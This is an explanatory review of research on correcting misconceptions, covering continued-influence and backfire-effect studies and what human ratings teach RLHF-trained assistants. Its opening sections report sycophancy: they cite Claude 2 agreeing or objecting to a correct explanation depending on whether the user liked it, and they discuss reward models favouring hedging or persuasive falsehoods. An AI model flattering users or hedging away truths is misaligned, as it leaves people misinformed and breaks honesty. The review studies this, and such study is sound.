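# Correcting misconceptions: when explanations change minds, and what AI models trained on human ratings learn from it

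## How correction studies and answer ratings work

A misconception is a false belief that many people hold, such as a popular myth about health or history. A correction is any message saying that a claim is false, with or without reasons. Psychologists have tested for decades when corrections work, and their results now also matter for AI assistants, which companies train partly on human ratings. People compare the assistants' answers, and training makes the preferred kind of answer more common. Users bring misconceptions to these assistants, so people's reactions to corrections can affect whether the next version of an assistant corrects users' misconceptions.

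A common misconception is that the sun looks yellow from space. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) includes it in a collection of 266 misconceptions, in the hardest of eight groups. The paper measures difficulty by the probability that Claude 2, a language model Anthropic released in 2023, gave to each claim being true. Suppose a user tells an assistant that the sun looks yellow from space and asks for a comment. The assistant could answer in four ways.

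| Kind of answer | What the assistant could write |
|---|---|
| Agreement | Yes, the sun is a yellow star, and astronauts see its colour even more clearly without air in the way. |
| Hedged answer | The sun's colour is a complicated subject, and it can look different depending on where you are. |
| Bare correction | I don't think that's right. The sun isn't yellow when viewed from space. |
| Explained correction | The sun looks white from space. Sunlight contains all the visible colours, and together they look white. Air scatters blue light out of the direct beam more than red, so from the ground the sun looks yellow or orange. |

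The agreeing answer is an example of sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering a user who should be corrected. The hedged answer contains nothing false, but it gives the user no reason to drop the belief. Many psychology papers call a bare correction a retraction. *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation*, for instance, contrasts retractions with refutations, which add an explanation.

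A model can reject a correct explanation when a user says they dislike it. Sharma and colleagues print two replies in which Claude 2 comments on a paragraph explaining why the sun is white in space. When the user said they liked the paragraph, the model praised its reasoning as valid. When the user said they disliked it, the model objected that the premise was flawed and that sunlight does not contain a true mix of all visible wavelengths. Two replies cannot show how often this happens, but they show that the wording of a request can change the answer a user gets.

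### What a correction study measures

In the simplest kind of correction study, people rate how strongly they believe a claim, read a correction and rate the claim again. A drop in the rating may be due to the correction, but ratings also change because people answer carelessly, think the matter over or hear about it elsewhere. Researchers therefore add a group that rates the claim twice without reading a correction.

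Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues (2022) used this design in two experiments with 388 and 532 people, reported in *The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability*. Participants rated 21 false claims, mixed with 21 true ones, from 0 to 10. About half of them read a correction after each false claim, and everyone rated the claims again three weeks later. Each was an explained correction of about 60 words that repeated the claim, marked it as false and added two or three sentences of explanation that referred to a reputable source. One false claim was that Marmite, a salty British spread, is mainly meat. The correction explained that Marmite is made of yeast extract and that vegans can eat it.

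Other studies plant a false claim first, which lets researchers also compare people who read a correction with people who never saw the claim. *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?* (Connor Desai and Reimers, 2022) describes the standard version, in which participants read a made-up news report about a warehouse fire. One group reads that carelessly stored flammable liquids caused the fire and later reads a correction. A second group reads the same claim without a correction, and a third reads a report that never mentions the liquids. Everyone then answers questions such as what could have caused the explosions, and the researchers count the answers that blame the liquids.

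The choice of comparison group can reverse the verdict on a correction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people rate from 0 to 100 how likely it is that flammable liquids caused the fire:

| Group | Average belief |
|---|---|
| Never saw the claim | 10 |
| Saw the claim, no correction | 60 |
| Saw the claim, then a correction | 30 |

The claim raised belief by 50 points, and the correction lowered it by 30. The correction looks like a success if we compare the corrected group with the uncorrected group, and like a failure if we compare it with people who never saw the claim, because the corrected group still believes the claim 20 points more than they do. Both readings are accurate. Much of the psychological literature concerns the belief that remains after a correction, and in particular the continued influence effect, in which people keep using a claim in their reasoning even though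 they remember its correction.

Connor Desai and Reimers had no group that never saw the false claim, so they could not tell how many people would have named the false cause without seeing it. Around a third of the participants who saw a correction still referred to that cause, but the researchers hesitated to conclude that the corrections had failed to remove the claim's influence. They did think that people who had not seen the claim were unlikely to give answers that counted as references to the cause under the study's scoring rules.

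Real data can be harder to interpret than the invented table. In *Improving debriefing practices for participants in social science experiments*, Clayton, Porter and colleagues (2024) tested the standard debrief, the notice at the end of a study that tells participants they have seen false content. People who had just read misinformation about COVID-19 vaccines were 14.3 percentage points more hesitant about vaccination than people who had read unrelated material. Among those who also read the debrief before answering, the gap was still 8.4 points, so the debrief did not remove all the harm. It is much less clear whether the debrief helped at all, because the 5.9-point difference has a standard error of 3.6 points. That result is consistent with a debrief that did nothing and with one that undid most of the damage.

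When a misconception is widespread, researchers can rarely compare people who have encountered it with people who haven't. Most adults have seen a yellow sun in countless drawings, for example, and no researcher can recruit a matching group who grew up without them. Studies of such beliefs have to rely on ratings from before the correction and on uncorrected groups. They can show that a correction lowered belief, but not whether belief fell to the level it would have among people who never encountered the claim. Obscure claims pose the opposite problem, because some readers first encounter the claim in the correction itself. *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences* includes a group for this case, which reads only the fact-check.

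### Points, d and r

Studies in this field report results in three main units. The simplest is points on a belief scale, where 0 means a person is sure the claim is false and 100 means they are sure it is true. Other scales convert easily to this one. For example, a drop from 7 to 4 on a scale of 0 to 10 equals a drop of 30 points.

Points are hard to compare across studies that ask different questions, so researchers often divide the difference between two group averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers spread around the average. The result is the standardised difference, d:

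$$d = \frac{\text{average of group 1} - \text{average of group 2}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

If individual answers in the invented fire study have a standard deviation of 25 points, the correction's 30-point effect is d = 1.2 and the remaining 20 points are d = 0.8. By a common convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If the answers follow a bell curve, d = 0.8 means the average person in the higher-scoring group scores higher than about 79% of the other group.

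Clayton and colleagues report one result in both units. They designed a better debrief, with a full fact-check and a button that participants had to click to affirm that they had seen false information. It made beliefs more accurate by over two points on a seven-point scale, a standardised effect (d) of 1.25. Two points are a third of the scale's six steps, or roughly 33 points out of 100. Some of that change may be compliance, and Clayton and colleagues ask for research on how sincere and lasting it is. Researchers can also use d to pool many studies. In *Debunking*, Chan, Jones and colleagues (2017) combined results from 6,878 participants and found d between 1.14 and 1.33 for the effect of corrections, and between 0.75 and 1.06 for the misinformation that persisted. The same body of studies therefore showed both a large effect of corrections and a large amount of remaining misinformation,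 much as in the invented table.

The correlation r describes how closely two measurements move together. It runs from −1 through 0, where there is no straight-line relation, to 1, where one measurement predicts the other perfectly. Some reviews state the effect of corrections as a correlation between receiving a correction and believing the claim. For two groups of equal size, the size of r follows from d:

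$$r = \frac{d}{\sqrt{d^2 + 4}}$$

A d of 1.2 corresponds to an r of about 0.51, and a d of 0.5 to an r of about 0.24. An r of 0.24 can look negligible to a reader used to d.

Correlation also measures reliability, the degree to which people give the same answer when they rate the same claim twice. Swire-Thompson, DeGutis and Lazer (2020), in *Searching for the Backfire Effect*, simulated answers to an unreliable question (r = 0.40) and a reliable one (r = 0.85) to show how noise can look like a backfire effect, in which a correction actually strengthens the belief it was meant to weaken. Suppose average belief is 50 and some people mark 10. Their low mark is partly chance, so even without a correction their second rating will on average be closer to 50, which is called regression to the mean. They will average 34 if r = 0.40 and 16 if r = 0.85. If a correction then lowers everyone's second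 rating by 15 points, these people go from 10 to 1 on the reliable question but from 10 to 19 on the unreliable one. The correction appears to have strengthened their belief, although it lowered every rating. Comparing them with a group that rates the unreliable question twice without a correction reveals the error, because the low raters in that group rise to 34.

### From ratings to a trained model

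Developers use people's judgments to shape an assistant's behaviour, mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They usually start with a language model that has already learned to imitate good example answers.

Raters, the people whose judgments the developer uses, then read a user's message with two or more answers and choose the one they prefer. These recorded choices are the preference data. For example, a rater might choose between the answer that agrees with the user about the sun and the one that corrects the user and explains why.

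Next the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict the choices. It gives every answer a score. The standard link between scores and choices is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If s(A) and s(B) are the scores of two answers to the same message, the probability that a rater prefers A is

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s(A) - s(B))}}$$

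The predicted chance that a rater prefers one answer to another depends only on the gap between their scores. A gap of 0 gives each answer a 50% chance, while a gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer about 73% and a gap of 3 about 95%. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible. The formula has no term for truth, so accuracy raises an answer's score only to the extent that raters choose accurate answers.

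In the last stage the assistant writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers usually add a penalty that keeps the assistant from drifting too far from its starting point. Some of the judgments used to train the reward model can come from an AI. Sharma and colleagues note that the reward model for Claude 2 learned from human judgments of helpfulness and AI judgments of harmlessness.

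Best-of-N sampling is a simpler way to use a reward model. The assistant writes N answers to the same message, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. A larger N selects more strongly for whatever the reward model scores highly, and the assistant itself does not change.

Because optimisation favours the highest score, a modest shift among raters can change which answer wins. For example, a reward model might give the explained correction about the sun a score of 1.2, the hedged answer 0.8, the agreeing answer 0.5 and the bare correction −0.5. Raters would then choose the explained correction over the hedged answer 60% of the time, and training would push the assistant towards explaining. If explanations were slightly less persuasive, or raters slightly more stubborn, the explained correction might score only 0.6. It would still beat the agreeing answer more often than not. But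 if 15 raters in a hundred switched to the hedged answer, the explained correction would beat it only 45% of the time, and training would push the assistant towards hedging.

### What raters could teach a model

Raters' choices could teach a model either to justify surprising truths persuasively or to avoid them. If a good explanation wins over people who hold a misconception, an assistant that explains well will get high scores, and training will make it better at explaining. If explanations leave most such people unconvinced, agreeing with them or hedging will score higher. A less welcome possibility is that raters reward persuasive answers whether or not they are true, in which case a polished argument that the sun is yellow could score as well as the truth.

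Correction studies test whether reading a correction changes the mind of someone who believes the claim, and whether giving reasons works better than just saying the claim is false. The hopeful answer depends on such changes of mind. But these studies alone can't show how people will rate a correction, since someone can accept it and still dislike its tone, or doubt it and still admire the writing. Rating experiments are needed to test whether a change in belief also changes which answer people choose.

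Raters also differ from participants in correction studies. Sharma and colleagues showed their raters a user's message and two answers, with minimal instructions to choose the better answer without checking facts elsewhere. Five people judged each of the 266 pairs. None of them was the user who had stated the misconception, and Sharma and colleagues expected this to make the judgments more reliable. It should help when a correction threatens a person's pride or politics. It helps less with a common misconception, such as the one about the sun, because many raters hold it too, and a rater with no stake in the answer has little reason to work through an unfamiliar explanation. When a company collects ratings from its users instead, the person who holds the misconception also rates the correction.

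Study participants and raters differ less in the time they spend than one might expect. Participants in the warehouse-fire experiments were also online workers, paid $1.50 for a task that typically took 16 minutes. But they spent that time on a single story and had to write answers about it, whereas a rater can finish with a pair of answers as soon as one looks better. A rater also sees the case for the falsehood beside the correction, which few correction studies arrange. The rater's choice records only a first reaction, while psychologists can measure beliefs again later. In *Correcting vaccine misinformation*, participants answered the same questions before the correction, immediately after it and a week later. Immediate choices give a reward model no information about whether the user still believes the explanation the following week.

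## Reading experiments: why a corrected claim persists and what an alternative explanation adds

Psychologists have used a story about a warehouse fire to study corrections since 1988, when Wilkes and Leatherbarrow tested whether readers can remove a false detail from an account they have already understood. *Exploring factors that mitigate the continued influence of misinformation* (Kan, Pizzonia and colleagues, 2021) describes the experiment. Participants read 13 short, time-stamped messages about the fire. They learned from the fifth that a closet held paint cans and gas cylinders, and from the twelfth that the closet had been empty. After a short delay, they answered questions such as what might have caused the toxic fumes. About 30% still relied on the paint and gas, and 97% of those participants correctly recalled the correction, so forgetting cannot explain the result.

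### The warehouse fire, message by message

Many later researchers have followed the version of the story in *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect* (Johnson and Seifert, 1994). Connor Desai and Reimers (2018), in *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*, ran it online and set out its 15 messages. The first five report the fire and give general details. The story also suggests that a short circuit in the wiring of a closet may have started the fire. The claim about the closet's contents arrives in message 6, and the groups read different texts from message 13 onwards:

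| Message | No correction | Correction only | Correction and another cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Cans of oil paint and gas cylinders were reportedly in the closet | Same | Same |
| 13 | The two injured firefighters have left hospital | The closet was empty before the fire | The closet was empty before the fire |
| 14 | The storage hall contained stationery | The storage hall contained stationery | Evidence points to arson |

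Each message stayed on the screen for at least ten seconds, and participants could not go back. They then typed answers to six inference questions, such as why the fire spread so quickly, which the story does not answer directly. Answers that mentioned only flammable things in general did not count as blaming the oil paint or gas cylinders. Six factual questions tested memory for the story. Two final questions tested whether participants had taken in the correction in message 13, because someone who blamed the gas cylinders might have missed it.

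Johnson and Seifert's first experiment also had a control group, who learned at once that the closet was empty and never read the false claim. People who read the claim and its correction remembered the story as well as the control group did, but they blamed the paint and gas far more often. *I know It's false, but I keep thinking as if it were* (Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek, 2023) reports the difference as d = 1.521, almost twice the usual threshold for a large effect. According to Kan and colleagues, over 90% of Johnson and Seifert's participants mentioned the volatile materials at least once. That is three times the share in the 1988 experiment, so neither figure can be taken as a general rate at which corrections fail. The share also depends partly on how many questions people answer, because each question is another chance to mention the claim.

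Laurent and colleagues repeated the comparison with 44 French speakers, who divided ten points among four possible answers to each inference question. The results agreed with the original ones. The two groups, of 21 and 23 people, were small but large enough to detect an effect of the size Johnson and Seifert had found.

In an earlier replication, Connor Desai and Reimers gave one group the correction without the original claim, so those readers first read about the oil paint and gas cylinders in the message that said they weren't there. They blamed the paint and gas as often as readers who saw both messages. Connor Desai and Reimers took this as a sign that mentioning the materials was enough to influence people's reasoning. Laurent and colleagues dispute this, arguing that the correction may have worked perfectly, or that people may think of such materials unprompted. The comparison can't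 show which explanation is right, because both groups read about the paint and gas.

### What changes when readers learn another cause

Johnson and Seifert also tested an alternative explanation, a different account that takes over the role of the false claim. Readers who received one along with the correction relied on the claim less than readers who received only the correction. According to Kan and colleagues, the readers given an alternative answered similarly to people who had never read the claim. Later experiments have usually found a smaller benefit, with the claim still influencing readers somewhat. Averages across many studies also favour adding an alternative.

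An alternative explanation does not always help. In the web version by Connor Desai and Reimers, 25 people read about the arson and 21 read only the correction. Both groups blamed the paint and gas much less than the uncorrected group, but reading about the arson had no clear added benefit. The data were about 2.8 times as likely if the arson explanation made no difference as if it did, which is weak evidence by the usual standards and does not outweigh the studies that found a benefit. The result still shows that a correction alone can work well enough to leave little for an alternative to improve.

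### Three accounts of persistence

The oldest explanation for these results was that people draw conclusions from a claim as they read and later fail to find and undo them all. If so, an early correction should work better than a late one, because readers have drawn fewer conclusions by then. Johnson and Seifert tested this by correcting the claim either immediately or later in the story. Readers who saw the immediate correction made just as many inferences from the false claim as those who saw the later one. Researchers have since proposed three other explanations.

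The first can be called the gap account. As people read, they build a mental model of the event, in which each part helps to explain others. The paint and gas explain the explosions, the fumes and the speed of the fire, and they suggest that someone was careless. If a reader removes them, those events no longer have a cause. On this account, people prefer a model with a discredited part to an incomplete one, so they keep using the paint and gas until they have another cause for the events. The account predicts that giving them one will help a great deal, and that extra detail will help little if it leaves the events unexplained. It also predicts that claims central to a story will persist more than side details, as Wilkes and Leatherbarrow found in 1988.

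According to the retrieval account, the error occurs when people answer a question. Both the claim and its correction are in memory, but a question about explosions brings gas cylinders to mind automatically, while recalling the correction takes effort. People can therefore fail to think of the correction when they answer, yet repeat it a minute later when a researcher asks for it. Anything that makes the correction easier to recall, or makes people more careful, should reduce the effect. *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010) reports that telling readers in advance about the continued influence effect reduced their reliance on the false claim but did not end it. A general warning that the media do not always check facts worked less well.

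Both accounts can explain why alternative explanations work. Arson fills the gap in the reader's mental model, but it also gives the reader a second answer that can compete with the gas cylinders in memory.

On the distrust account, readers may have good reasons to keep some belief in the claim. Connor Desai and Reimers point out that the usual correction gives no hint of why anyone reported the paint and gas. A reader with two conflicting reports and no explanation may not know which to trust. In an example with invented numbers, a reader starts with a 10% belief that the closet held gas cylinders (odds of 1 to 9). The first report multiplies the odds by 4, which makes them 4 to 9, a belief of 31%. An equally strong correction divides the odds by 4 and returns belief to 10%. If the reader trusts the correction less, so that it only halves the odds, they become 2 to 9 and belief falls only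 to 18%.

That reader has made no mistake of memory or logic. But as the example shows, the distrust account holds only if readers find the correction less convincing than the original report. If the account is right, a more credible correction should work better, and explaining how the false report came about should help.

*Causal Persuasion* (Burkovskaya and Starkov, 2026) uses a formal economic model to give a different reason why removing a cause can be harder than replacing one. In the model, a speaker tries to change a listener's causal beliefs by pointing out further variables. The listener sees the true statistical relations among all the variables they know about and gives up a causal belief only when it no longer fits those relations, so the speaker can debunk only false causal links. A reversed link, for example, is easy to debunk. If the listener thinks that y causes x when in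 fact x causes y, the speaker can point to another cause of y that is unrelated to x. If y caused x, this other cause would also affect x through y, and in the data it doesn't. Showing that two correlated variables have no causal link is much harder, because the speaker must reveal every common cause. In the paper's example, ability and social skills raise both earnings and the chance of taking an MBA, while the degree itself adds nothing to earnings. A listener who hears only about ability still sees a correlation between degrees and earnings, and can keep believing that the degree raises earnings. The listener in this model has complete data and a perfect memory, so the result concerns what evidence can prove. Readers of a fire story may keep a false belief for other reasons.

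### Naming the false claim and replacing it

A correction that offers an alternative often also repeats the false claim, so it is hard to tell which of the two helped. Kan and colleagues tested the two separately in three experiments with students. In the first, students read that the passengers in a minibus accident were elderly and later read one of four corrections. Two said that the passengers were not elderly, and the other two said only that police had corrected the information about the passengers. One of each pair also said that the passengers were schoolchildren. The second experiment used a burglary in which thieves had supposedly stolen a minivan. The third used a fire in a laundromat, with a false claim about either its cause or how it spread.

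Every experiment had one group that read the claim without a correction and one that never read the claim. The table gives the share of answers that relied on the false claim, in percentage points above the group that never read it. The figures are Kan and colleagues' averages converted to a common scale. For the laundromat, they count only answers that chose the false claim alone.

| What participants read | Minibus | Burglary | Laundromat |
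|---|---|---|---|
| Correction names the false claim and gives an alternative | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Correction gives an alternative only | 4 | 15 | −1 |
| Correction names the false claim only | 14 | 9 | 12 |
| Correction does neither | 46 | 28 | 27 |
| No correction | 46 | 21 | 26 |

Corrections that did neither were useless, probably because readers could not tell what had changed. When Kan and colleagues asked directly about the minibus passengers, 95.6% of people who had read the vague correction answered that the passengers were elderly, compared with 96.7% of people who had read no correction. The vague correction told readers that some information about the passengers was wrong, but not that their age was wrong. This result shows how an unclear correction can fail, but it explains little about why people keep relying on a claim they know to be false.

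The corrections that named the false claim but gave no alternative are a better test of that. In the minibus story, 38.1% of readers given such a correction still chose "elderly" from a list of three age groups, although the correction had ruled it out. Only 6.7% did so when the correction also mentioned the schoolchildren. The gap account predicts this, because readers who know only that the passengers weren't elderly have no other age group to substitute.

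An alternative seems to help most when readers can see which belief it replaces. In the minibus story, readers who learned that the passengers were schoolchildren could work out for themselves that they were not elderly. The alternative in the burglary correction mentioned the minivan but not its theft, so readers could add the new information without dropping the old. In that story, naming the false claim worked better than giving an alternative without naming the claim.

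Kan and colleagues also tested whether any correction removed the claim's influence completely. Two groups can fail to differ significantly because they are small, so the researchers used an equivalence test, which checks whether any difference is small enough to ignore. In the burglary and laundromat stories, people who read the fullest correction were equivalent by this test to people who had never read the claim. In the minibus story, no group met the test, although the fullest correction left a difference of only three points.

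The results do not prove that a correction needs both parts to remove the false claim's influence. In the laundromat experiment, the group who read an alternative without the false claim narrowly failed the equivalence test (p = 0.064, against a limit of 0.05). Yet that group chose the false answer slightly less often than the group that passed. With 35 people in one group and 38 in the other, chance could easily have reversed the two results.

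The laundromat experiment also shows how a question's format can make a belief seem to persist. Participants could tick several answers. When the correction replaced clogged dryer vents with faulty wiring as the cause of the fire, readers ticked both causes on 56% of questions. Kan and colleagues interpret this as indecision between two active explanations. But people who had never read about the vents ticked them on 62% of questions, presumably because clogged vents are a plausible cause of a laundromat fire.

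Kan and colleagues' experiment also gives little support to the idea that central claims resist correction more than side details. They report that false claims about the fire's cause were harder to dislodge than false claims about its spread. When every answer that included the false claim was counted, the averages were 68% for the cause and 18% for the spread. But among people who had never read either claim, the averages were 62% and 12%, so the 50-point gap was there without the claims.

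### Explaining where a falsehood came from

An explained correction can also include how the false claim arose. For example, an assistant could tell a user that a myth began with a printing error, or that a company invented it to sell a product. If the distrust account is right, this should help, because the user learns why someone made the claim.

Connor Desai and Reimers tested whether explaining why the original report was wrong makes a correction more effective. In their experiment, 365 people read the warehouse story as a series of social media posts. One group read a bare correction, a second learned that the original report was an honest mistake, a third learned that it was a lie, and a fourth read no correction. The fourth group blamed the paint and gas about three times as often as any of the other three, which did not clearly differ from one another. Readers who learned of the mistake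 blamed the paint and gas 0.89 times as often as readers of the bare correction, with a plausible range from 0.56 to 1.32. That range includes both a useful benefit and some harm, so the experiment rules out only a large benefit.

A second experiment, with 158 people, again found no advantage in explaining the mistake or the lie. It added a story about a van crash, in which readers were first told that the driver had been drinking. Corrections worked far better in this story than in the warehouse story. Among readers of the bare correction, 22% acknowledged it but still blamed drink at least once, compared with 65% who acknowledged the warehouse correction but still blamed the paint and gas at least once. Connor Desai and Reimers had matched the two stories in length and in the position of the claim, and could not say why the results differed. Much of what psychologists know about continued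 influence comes from the warehouse fire story, whose false claim may be unusually hard to correct.

Connor Desai and Reimers describe an earlier study in which Bush and colleagues, also using the warehouse fire, tested corrections that explained how the mistake arose. Some readers learned that an expected delivery of paint and gas had not arrived, and others that the closet held coffee and soda cans. These corrections had only a marginal advantage over corrections without an explanation. The gap account can explain why the explanations helped so little, since they make the original mistake understandable but don't supply another cause for the explosion.

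The results are harder to fit with the simplest form of the distrust account. Connor Desai and Reimers suggest that learning someone lied gives readers a reason to reject the claim, but may also make them suspicious of everyone else in the story, including the person who issues the correction. An admitted mistake could likewise make them doubt the rest of the report. If so, explaining where the claim came from would have two effects that cancel out, which would fit the distrust account, though neither experiment measured suspicion.

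### Reminders of the false claim

A writer who gives the true cause must also decide whether to mention the false one. Repeating a false claim might make it more familiar and therefore more believable, a concern in research on backfire effects. But repeating it might also help readers notice that it conflicts with the truth.

In *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction*, Wong, Yu and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 74 students as they read 12 news stories, each made up of two short passages. In one story, the first passage reported that someone had deliberately lit a bushfire. The second passage either left this claim uncorrected, reported that lightning had started the fire, or reminded readers of the original claim before reporting that lightning was the cause. Both corrections gave an alternative explanation and differed mainly in whether they included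 the reminder.

The students then rated statements that made more sense if the original claim was true, such as that someone could legally be punished for the fire. On a scale from 0 to 1, where higher scores meant more reliance on the original claim, they averaged 0.70 without a correction, 0.55 with the correction and 0.49 with the correction and reminder. The reminder's benefit was only just statistically significant.

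The remaining 0.49 does not measure how many people still believed an arsonist set the fire. Wong and colleagues had no group that never read the claim, and people could agree with some statements for other reasons. For example, a reader who knows that lightning caused this fire can still agree that the government should spend more on preventing arson.

The reminder had a larger effect on what people remembered. When Wong and colleagues asked about the cause of each event, 77% of answers after a reminder gave the true cause, against 65% without one. After a reminder, 53% of answers mentioned that the reported cause had changed, against 32% without one. Many readers who saw no reminder could therefore name the lightning but didn't mention that it had replaced another explanation. Some may have known this but left it out because the question asked only for the cause.

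Eye movements showed that, after allowing for length, students spent longer on passages that contained a correction and less time on the sentences at the beginning and end that had nothing to do with the cause. Part of this shift may come from a time limit on each passage, because extra time on one sentence left less for the others. With a reminder, students read slightly faster, at 219 words a minute instead of 210. They looked at the words about the true cause for about as long with or without a reminder, so the reminder did not work by making them study the true cause for longer. Wong and colleagues think it made the whole passage easier to understand.

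Wong and colleagues also tested working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. If the continued influence effect occurs because readers fail to combine the claim and the correction while reading, people with better working memory should be less prone to it. They found no such relation and take this as evidence against that explanation. But their two memory tests had reliabilities of only 0.31 and 0.35, and scores that noisy can hide a real relation. Skilled readers did rely less on corrected claims, and the tests of reading skill were much more reliable.

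### Refutation texts

Science teachers have to correct beliefs that their pupils brought to class, and educational researchers have studied a kind of passage for the purpose, the refutation text. Its writer states the misconception, says outright that it is wrong and explains the correct account. A passage on the seasons could read as follows:

> Many people think that summer comes when the Earth is closest to the sun. That is wrong. The Earth is closest to the sun in early January, during the northern winter. Summer comes to the half of the Earth that tilts towards the sun, because the sun is higher in the sky there and the days are longer.

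An ordinary textbook passage would have only the last sentence, which gives the correct explanation. A pupil could learn it well enough to pass a test and still think that the Earth is closer to the sun in summer, either combining the two ideas or using whichever one comes to mind. The first three sentences make that harder because they put the misconception next to a fact that contradicts it.

Researchers who study these texts think that people revise a belief more easily when they have the old and new ideas in mind together. The psychologists Kendeou and O'Brien, as summarised by Kan and colleagues, propose that the old idea then stays in memory and competes with the new one. As the new idea becomes connected to other things the person knows, it gets stronger and suppresses the old idea more often, but never erases it. A pupil who understands why a tilted Earth has longer summer days has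 more such connections than one who has only memorised the word "tilt". The account implies that gains can fade, since a pupil who forgets the explanation still has the misconception.

The experiments on stories support parts of this account. The reminders in Wong and colleagues' study served the same purpose as the first sentence about the seasons, and they made readers more likely to mention that the explanation had changed. In the burglary experiment, an alternative explanation worked much better when the correction also identified the false claim. Detailed accounts of why a claim is wrong helped people update their beliefs in work by Kendeou, Swire and their colleagues, according to Connor Desai and Reimers, whose own accounts of lies and mistakes did not. None of this shows how much a pupil gains from a refutation text or how long the gain lasts, because Wong and colleagues questioned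 people minutes after they read the stories, which were new to them.

In the study by Swire-Thompson and colleagues, the corrections of the Marmite claim and other misconceptions have the same structure. The explained correction an assistant might give about the sun does not restate the misconception, because the user has just stated it and already has it in mind.

### From invented stories to real misconceptions

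The explanations that worked best in these experiments gave readers something true to believe in place of the falsehood. For a misconception, that often means explaining the observation that made it believable. People think the sun is yellow because it looks yellow from the ground. A correction that describes how air scatters blue light explains what they have seen, so they can give up the belief without doubting what they saw. If an assistant told them instead that the idea comes from children's drawings, they still wouldn't know why the sun looks yellow.

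The experiments used much easier alternatives than this. Arson, lightning and schoolchildren need no explanation, and each is about as plausible as the claim it replaces. A surprising truth usually seems less plausible at first than the misconception, because the misconception seems obvious and the truth may depend on unfamiliar science. A reader may not understand the explanation, or may understand it and still not believe it. Kan and colleagues did not vary the plausibility of the claim or its replacement in their experiments, and they recommend research on how both affect people's readiness to change their minds.

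Readers of invented stories have also known the false claim for only a few minutes and have no stake in it. Someone who has believed since childhood that the sun is yellow has connected that belief to many others, which could make it harder to replace. On the other hand, readers of the warehouse story have nothing to check the correction against, because the fire never happened. People who learn that Marmite is made of yeast extract can look at the label or remember a vegan friend who eats it. Explanations of real facts can draw on such knowledge, so they may persuade people better than the corrections in invented stories.

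Researchers have also found continued influence outside invented stories. Connor Desai and Reimers cite studies of political claims, false beliefs about education and common myths, such as the idea that liars give themselves away through physical tics. Some of the same processes therefore probably affect real misconceptions, but the percentages from the warehouse fire don't apply to them, just as they didn't apply to the van crash.

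## Survey experiments: the backfire effect and its failed replications

Corrections seem most likely to fail when a false belief supports someone's politics. Researchers study such beliefs with survey experiments, in which people read a politician's claim, with or without a correction, and then say what they believe. In 2010 two political scientists reported that corrections sometimes strengthened false beliefs, and many journalists concluded that fact-checking was useless or harmful. Much larger studies have since found almost no sign of this backfire effect.

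### The question about Iraq's weapons

Nyhan and Reifler (2010), in *When Corrections Fail*, wrote mock news articles and tested them on students at a Catholic university in the American Midwest. In autumn 2005, 130 students read an article about a campaign speech in which President George W. Bush defended the invasion of Iraq by citing the risk that Saddam Hussein would pass weapons to terrorists. For some students, the article added that a CIA report had found no stockpiles of illicit weapons and no programme to produce them at the time of the invasion.

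The students then rated their agreement, on a five-point scale, with a statement that Iraq had an active weapons programme and large stockpiles just before the invasion, but that Saddam hid or destroyed the weapons before American troops arrived. Among conservatives, 32% agreed without the correction and 64% agreed with it. Among everyone else, agreement fell from 22% to 13%.

Nyhan and Reifler proposed that people argue in their heads against unwelcome facts and can end up with more reasons for their belief than they had before. They doubted that distrust of the media was enough to explain the result, since a conservative who distrusted the article could have ignored the correction.

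In spring 2006 they tested 197 students on several claims. The table shows what the corrections did in the group most likely to hold each belief:

| Claim | Group | Effect of the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq had weapons but hid or destroyed them (2005) | Conservatives | Agreement rose from 32% to 64% |
| Iraq had weapons (2006, simpler wording) | Conservatives | Belief fell |
| Bush's tax cuts raised government revenue (2006) | Conservatives | Agreement rose from 36% to 67% |
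| Bush banned stem cell research (2006) | Liberals | No clear change |

The study included only 33 conservatives in 2005 and 60 in 2006. With 33 people divided between two versions of an article, a difference of 32 percentage points has a standard error of about 17 points. The difference would have disappeared if four or five people had answered differently. In their main analysis, Nyhan and Reifler used all 130 students and the full five-point scale, and found a clear difference between how liberals and conservatives reacted. But the size of the rise among conservatives was still very uncertain.

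The wording of the 2005 statement may also have contributed to the result. It said that Saddam had hidden or destroyed the weapons, so a student could accept that Iraq had none when the troops arrived and still agree with it. The correction also mentioned that Saddam had destroyed chemical weapons, although in the 1990s. In 2006 Nyhan and Reifler removed the claim about hiding or destroying weapons from the statement and the reference to the 1990s from the correction, and the backfire effect disappeared. They suggested that the simpler wording might be the reason, or that the war mattered less to conservatives by then, or that the Bush administration had stopped relying on the weapons to justify it.

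### Fifty-two issues

Wood and Porter (2019), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,100 people in five experiments. They chose polarised topics and politicians from both parties. They told Poynter (2016), an American journalism institute, that they had expected backfire effects among both liberals and conservatives. Instead, people in both groups generally moved towards the facts, though more readily when a correction contradicted the other side.

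Wood and Porter also reused the article about Bush and Iraq. At the time of the interview, they had tested 36 issues on 8,100 people, and only the Iraq issue had produced a backfire effect. The effect appeared with a convoluted survey question and disappeared with a simpler one. The abstract of the published paper reports no backfire on any issue and does not mention this exception. If the convoluted question produced a backfire effect again in a new sample, the 2005 result was probably more than a fluke of 33 students, and the wording becomes a more likely cause.

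Some critics objected that Wood and Porter often corrected what a politician had implied rather than said. For example, Hillary Clinton spoke of an epidemic of gun violence, and the correction pointed out that gun violence had fallen by half in 20 years. A reader could accept that fact without rejecting anything Clinton had said. Wood and Porter replied that they had tested literal corrections separately and that people responded to them just as well.

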